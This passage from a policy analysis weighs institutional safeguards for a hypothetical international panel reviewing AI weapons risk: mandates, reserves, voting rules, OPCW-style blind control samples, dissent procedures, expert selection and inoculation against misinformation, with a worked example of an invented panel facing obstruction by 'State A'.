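Good rules could protect the AI weapons-risk review panel from a hostile vote or a budget cut, but they could not make a powerful government hand over evidence. Most safeguards also require money or time, or make governments less willing to join.

### Why some international organisations survive

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 had ceased to exist by 2015. Global organisations lasted longer than regional ones. Technical and scientific bodies were less likely than others to disappear, and security bodies were more likely to. A panel on AI and weapons would be both technical and concerned with security, so this pattern does not clearly predict whether it would survive.

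Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, looked for features that help international organisations survive. In a sample of 150, they compared the 36 that had died without a successor by 2014 with others that had survived to the same age, allowing for wars, recessions and other outside pressures. The size of the permanent staff mattered most. The estimates imply that organisations with more than 50 staff died at between a tenth and a quarter of the rate of smaller ones. Only four large ones died, including the League of Nations. Staff can broker compromises and look for other donors, as the UN agency for Palestinian refugees did when the United States announced in 2018 that it would end its funding.

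The true effect of staff size is probably smaller than Debre and Dijkstra found. They counted an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, and records were thinnest for organisations that had failed, so they may have counted some larger failed organisations as small. Governments may also give more staff to organisations they already want to keep.

An international organisation can usually survive a hostile member's departure. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organisations in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* and found that withdrawals in general did not raise the risk of death. When a founding member left, the risk in the following year was about five times as high. When an economically powerful member left, the organisation was more likely to survive, but that estimate is so extreme that it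 probably means no organisation in the data died the year after such an exit. About 40 per cent of the states that left later rejoined.

All three studies have limits as a guide for an expert panel. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excluded bodies created by other international organisations, such as the UN's sanctions panels, and notes that such bodies died faster than others between 1981 and 1992. Survival is also a low standard. An organisation counts as alive in these datasets if it has three members, a secretariat and one full meeting every ten years, so a review panel could survive without reviewing anything.

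Newer research covers usefulness as well as survival. Sommerer, Verhaegen and Dijkstra (2026), in *The Effect of Institutional Design on IOs’ Ability to Deal with Challenges*, showed 763 experts pairs of fictional organisations and asked which would survive and keep doing their jobs. The experts thought states' compliance with the organisation's rules mattered a great deal. They thought a quick reaction helped most in a funding crisis, and leaders who proposed their own policies helped most against gridlock. These are expert opinions about imaginary cases, but they suggest that no single design protects against everything.

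### Keeping the panel open and funded

A mandate that continues until governments vote to end it would protect the panel from closure by veto or deadlock. The best evidence is that the sanctions on North Korea, which have no expiry date, remained in force after the panel that monitored them closed. Debre and Dijkstra found no benefit from flexible treaties, but they counted sunset clauses together with amendment procedures, so we can infer little about expiry dates from their result.

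The drawback of a permanent mandate is that it also protects a panel that is incompetent or has finished its work. Governments could hold a review every five years to recommend changes, but the panel would continue if they failed to agree. Some governments might still refuse to create a panel that is hard to close, or might agree only if it had weaker powers.

The usual protection against defunding is assessed contributions, which members are legally required to pay. These are safer than the donations the IPCC relies on, but governments can still pay late, as the United States did at the OPCW in 2002. Penalties are slow. A UN member loses its General Assembly vote only when it owes at least two full years' dues. The panel would therefore need a reserve that could replace its largest member's payments for about two years. Members would have to pay extra for several years to build it, and finance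 ministries dislike leaving money idle.

### Adopting and publishing findings

If governments must adopt a finding, majority voting prevents one of them from blocking it. OPCW members used a two-thirds vote to restore the power to assign blame in Syria, over Russia's objections. But a majority can also vote against a panel, as happened with Yemen. Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with majority voting were more likely than others to cease to exist during roughly their first ten years, and less likely afterwards. The pattern is uncertain because only 12 of the 60 organisations with majority voting in their sample ceased to exist.

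The panel would be safer still if its experts published findings on their own authority, without a vote, as the UN's AI panel does. Governments could attach replies. The findings would lose some political weight, since no government would have approved the text.

The experts should also publish by default, on a date fixed in advance. This would make it harder for a government to capture the panel by delaying its reports, a tactic Russia used against the North Korea panel in 2018. The panel would need a rule that limits a protected annex to details that could help someone build a weapon or mount an attack, or that reveal a genuine trade secret. Embarrassment to a government would not be a reason to put something there. Someone outside both the panel and the reviewed government would have to check each decision to withhold details, which would slow publication.

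### Blind control samples

The OPCW has a good way to show that its laboratories are reliable without asking anyone to trust them. The OPCW says its inspectors split a sample into eight parts. The inspected state keeps one, the inspectors use two on site, and five are available for laboratories elsewhere. At least two independent laboratories analyse the sample.

Each laboratory receives three unlabelled containers: the real sample, a control to which the OPCW has added a known chemical, and a blank with nothing suspicious in it. A careless laboratory may miss the chemical in the control, and one that wants to report a nerve agent regardless of the evidence does not know which container to choose.

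In a trial described in the OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003), laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States all identified the control chemical and found nothing in the blank. They also agreed on the main chemical in the "real" sample, which a laboratory in Singapore had prepared. One of the three found a second chemical after concentrating the sample. Each had 14 days, and the whole exercise took about a month. It needed sealed containers, escorts and special permission to fly the samples, which any pilot could still refuse to carry. The OPCW concluded that in a real case its own laboratory would need guards around the clock.

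The laboratories must also keep requalifying. Under the standard described by the OPCW (2026), a laboratory needs three A grades, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. A laboratory that fails can no longer receive real samples.

Even a control sample that works as intended can be used to attack a panel's findings. In March 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russia. The following month Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different agent, BZ, and its precursor in the samples, as reported in CTV News' *OPCW chief rejects Russia claim of 2nd Salisbury nerve agent*. He added that NATO countries had possessed BZ and Russia had not. Four days later the OPCW's head replied that the precursor had been in the control sample. He said in a statement quoted in Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion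 and fact* (2018) that both laboratories had correctly reported it.

Lavrov's claim was effective because few people knew that control samples existed. The OPCW was also reluctant to argue in public. Its head says in *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018) that the secretariat will not respond publicly to governments' statements, even critical ones. A review panel could explain its controls before any case arises and leave a sealed description of each control with an outsider, who would open it if a dispute broke out.

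AI models are harder to disguise than chemicals, because an experienced tester may recognise a model from its style. But the panel could have a developer train one copy of a model to be unusually good at guiding novices through a harmless laboratory task, and another to be bad at it. Independent teams would then test both copies alongside the real model without knowing which was which. If a team could not tell the two copies apart, nobody should rely on its findings about the real model.

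The panel could also run a government's own test on the control models. In the invented example, State A had tested its model only with written questions. If one control model gave people much more practical help than the other but both scored the same on State A's questions, the panel could publish that comparison without revealing anything dangerous. However, someone would first have to show that the two models differed in a trial with human participants, which can take months. The panel also could not use controls to prove that the government has supplied the same model that the company sells.

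### Dissent and mistakes

A written dissent procedure prevents an expert acting for a government from keeping a finding out of the report, and gives an honest dissenter less reason to leak. The North Korea panel informally used footnotes to record dissent in 2021, while the OPCW attached no dissent to its Douma report. A review panel could print a two-page dissent from each member who identifies the evidence or reasoning they think is wrong, with the majority's reply beside it.

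A government would certainly quote the dissent, and an expert under orders would be guaranteed a platform. That is still better than letting the same expert delete the passage in private.

A panel also needs a public procedure for handling errors, because a panel that is slow to admit one is easy to discredit. The IPCC adopted such a procedure after the glacier affair. A panel could publish a list of reported errors and set a deadline for answering each one. To keep campaigners from flooding the list, it could require every report to name a passage and give a reason, and it could answer duplicates together. Some reports of real errors would be badly explained, so staff would have to read the rejected reports too, which would leave them less time for reviews.

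### Choosing and replacing the experts

Public declarations of interests would help the panel answer the accusation that companies or governments have bought the experts. They would also let critics name a specific conflict, as Ukraine did with Russia's nominee to the UN's AI panel. But some good candidates would refuse to publish their shareholdings, and a foreign intelligence service could use the declarations to look for people with money problems. The panel could publish the type of each interest and a broad range for its value, and give the exact figures to an outside ethics committee. Before the experts vote, the committee should decide who must stand aside. Otherwise governments will look for conflicts only among the experts who voted against them.

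Staggered terms, under which only some of the experts leave each year, make it harder to capture a panel in a single round of appointments. But they do not help if one government can block replacements. The World Trade Organization's appeals court had seven judges on staggered terms and needed three to hear a case. Appointments required consensus among the organization's members. The United States blocked every appointment from 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals. A simple remedy is to let experts stay until their successors arrive, but a government that likes the current experts can then keep them by blocking everyone else, so extensions should be limited to perhaps a year.

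The head and staff also need protection, since much depends on how they respond to an attack. *The Survival of International Organizations* (Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues, 2025), which draws on six case studies and more than 100 interviews, found that officials' ability to answer a threat depended on leadership, organisational structure and outside connections. A rule against dismissing the head without an independent hearing would have helped José Bustani at the OPCW, but it would also delay the removal of a head who deserved to be dismissed.

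### A successor outside the parent body

Closing the panel would achieve less if another body could take over its work at once. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) found that, of 26 major organisations that governments had ended, 21 passed on legal or institutional features and assets to others. That share is probably higher than a review panel could expect, because governments often end an organisation to merge or replace it.

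To avoid a gap like the one after the North Korea panel closed, a group of universities or willing governments could agree beforehand to take over a review panel's testing methods, control models and published reports, and to offer its staff contracts. They could not take over the protected annexes, because State A would be unlikely to share secrets with the panel if it knew they might pass to a body it had never joined. Preparing a successor also gives governments an excuse to neglect the original panel, since they can say someone else will do the work.

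### Do advance warnings work?

A panel might also warn its audience about a misleading argument, with a short rebuttal, before they encounter it. Psychologists call this inoculation.

In 2017 Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues tested this by asking just over 2,000 Americans what share of climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change. Telling people it was 97 per cent raised their estimates by about 20 percentage points. Showing them a misleading petition, supposedly signed by thousands of scientists who disagreed, lowered the estimates by about nine. When people saw both, the effects almost cancelled out. Adding a general warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved a gain of about 6.5 points. A detailed warning, which explained that some of the signatures were fake and few of the signatories were climate scientists, preserved almost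 13. In 2020 Matt Williams and Christina Bond repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance and broadly confirmed the result.

Later tests have been less encouraging. In 2023 Tobia Spampatti and colleagues reported an experiment on 6,816 people in 12 countries. They tried six kinds of message, on subjects such as scientific consensus and trust in scientists, before showing people real climate disinformation. The messages gave almost no protection, with every effect below 0.2 standard deviations. In a YouTube trial published in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues found that short videos about manipulation techniques made viewers about five percentage points better at recognising those techniques.

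Warning people about misinformation could also make them too suspicious. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of online games that teach players how misinformation works, and found that players became more inclined to call headlines false, including true ones. A panel that issued broad warnings about propaganda might therefore reduce trust in its own reports.

The detailed warning of 2017 is the better example to follow. The panel could attach a note to each finding explaining why it had withheld some evidence and why a newer version of the model would not fix a faulty test. The note should not describe future critics as dishonest, because some of them will be right. No experiment shows that such a note would influence diplomats, who often have instructions to follow whatever they personally believe.

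### When one safeguard undermines another

Majority rule makes it hard for a powerful government to block a finding, but that government may then leave or never join. The research on withdrawals suggests that the panel would probably survive. But it might be unable to continue its work. Without the United States, for example, it would have no government assessment to review for many of the most important models. A consensus rule would keep more powerful governments on the panel, but each could then block any criticism of itself.

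The panel could protect the secrets of a government it reviews without giving that government a say over the conclusion. For example, the government could exclude reviewers from a rival country, check the report for dangerous details and publish a reply, but it could not choose every reviewer or stop the report. Some governments would still refuse to take part, but a panel without them seems better than one that can publish only what they like.

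Secrecy creates a similar problem. The OPCW does not say which laboratories worked on a case, and its *Designated Laboratories* describes this confidentiality as protecting their independence. Confidentiality makes it harder for governments to pressure the laboratories, but it also means outsiders cannot check whether a particular laboratory had a conflict of interest. A review panel that hid its testers' names for the same reason would weaken its own disclosure rules. It could instead name the pool of approved testers and publish their declarations without saying who had worked on which model.

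A protected annex has no equally good remedy. The panel could let specialists from several countries outside the dispute read it and say publicly whether it supports the finding. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the annex, a short code that would change if anyone altered the document. This would show that the panel had not rewritten its evidence later, but most people would still have to rely on the specialists' account of the evidence.

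### The invented panel under new rules

Some of these safeguards would have changed the outcome for the invented panel. The table keeps the original membership, votes and budget.

| Change | Under the old rules | Under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate continues unless two-thirds of those voting end it | If 14 governments abstain, State A and eight allies can prevent renewal | With the same abstentions, State A needs 18 votes to close the panel and has nine |
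| The reserve grows from €2 million to €10 million | Without State A's €5 million, the panel cuts its testing, travel and meetings by more than a third in the first year | No cuts for two years |
| The experts publish without a government vote | The same nine votes and 14 abstentions block the finding | State A can reply but cannot block |
| A finding needs two-thirds of the experts still sitting, instead of ten | If two of the 11 supporters stand aside, the finding fails with nine | Nine of 13 is enough |

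The reserve would take four years to build if members paid an extra 10 per cent a year, and the panel would be vulnerable in the meantime. If State B also withheld its €4 million, a €10 million reserve would last only about 13 months. The reserve is still a better bargain than capping each member's share at 10 per cent. A cap would limit the amount State A could withhold to €2 million, but the smaller members would have to pay 45 per cent more every year. Sharing State A's missing payment would cost them a third more, and only in the years when it refused to pay.

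The new voting rule for experts also has a limit. The finding survives if three supporters stand aside, leaving eight of 12 votes in favor, but fails if four do, leaving seven of 11. State A would therefore still have a reason to look for conflicts of interest.

The panel would be better protected if an independent committee chose the experts from a list of nominees, so that no government could fill a seat by itself. Barring State A from voting on its own case would achieve little if governments still voted on findings, because its eight allies would need only 16 abstentions instead of 14. Longer terms would not stop capture either. If the experts served five years instead of three, three seats would come up each year instead of five, and State A could still gain the two it needs in one round.

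None of these rules gives the panel access to State A's test records. State A could keep paying and voting, and send only a summary of its assessment. The panel could then report that it had been unable to verify the assessment, which would be accurate but easy to ignore. Under a stronger rule, members would agree in advance to treat an unverified assessment as no assessment when deciding whether their ministries may buy the model. State A's company would lose sales, which would give State A a reason to cooperate but also a reason not to join the panel. Governments that depended on the company's models might not enforce the rule.
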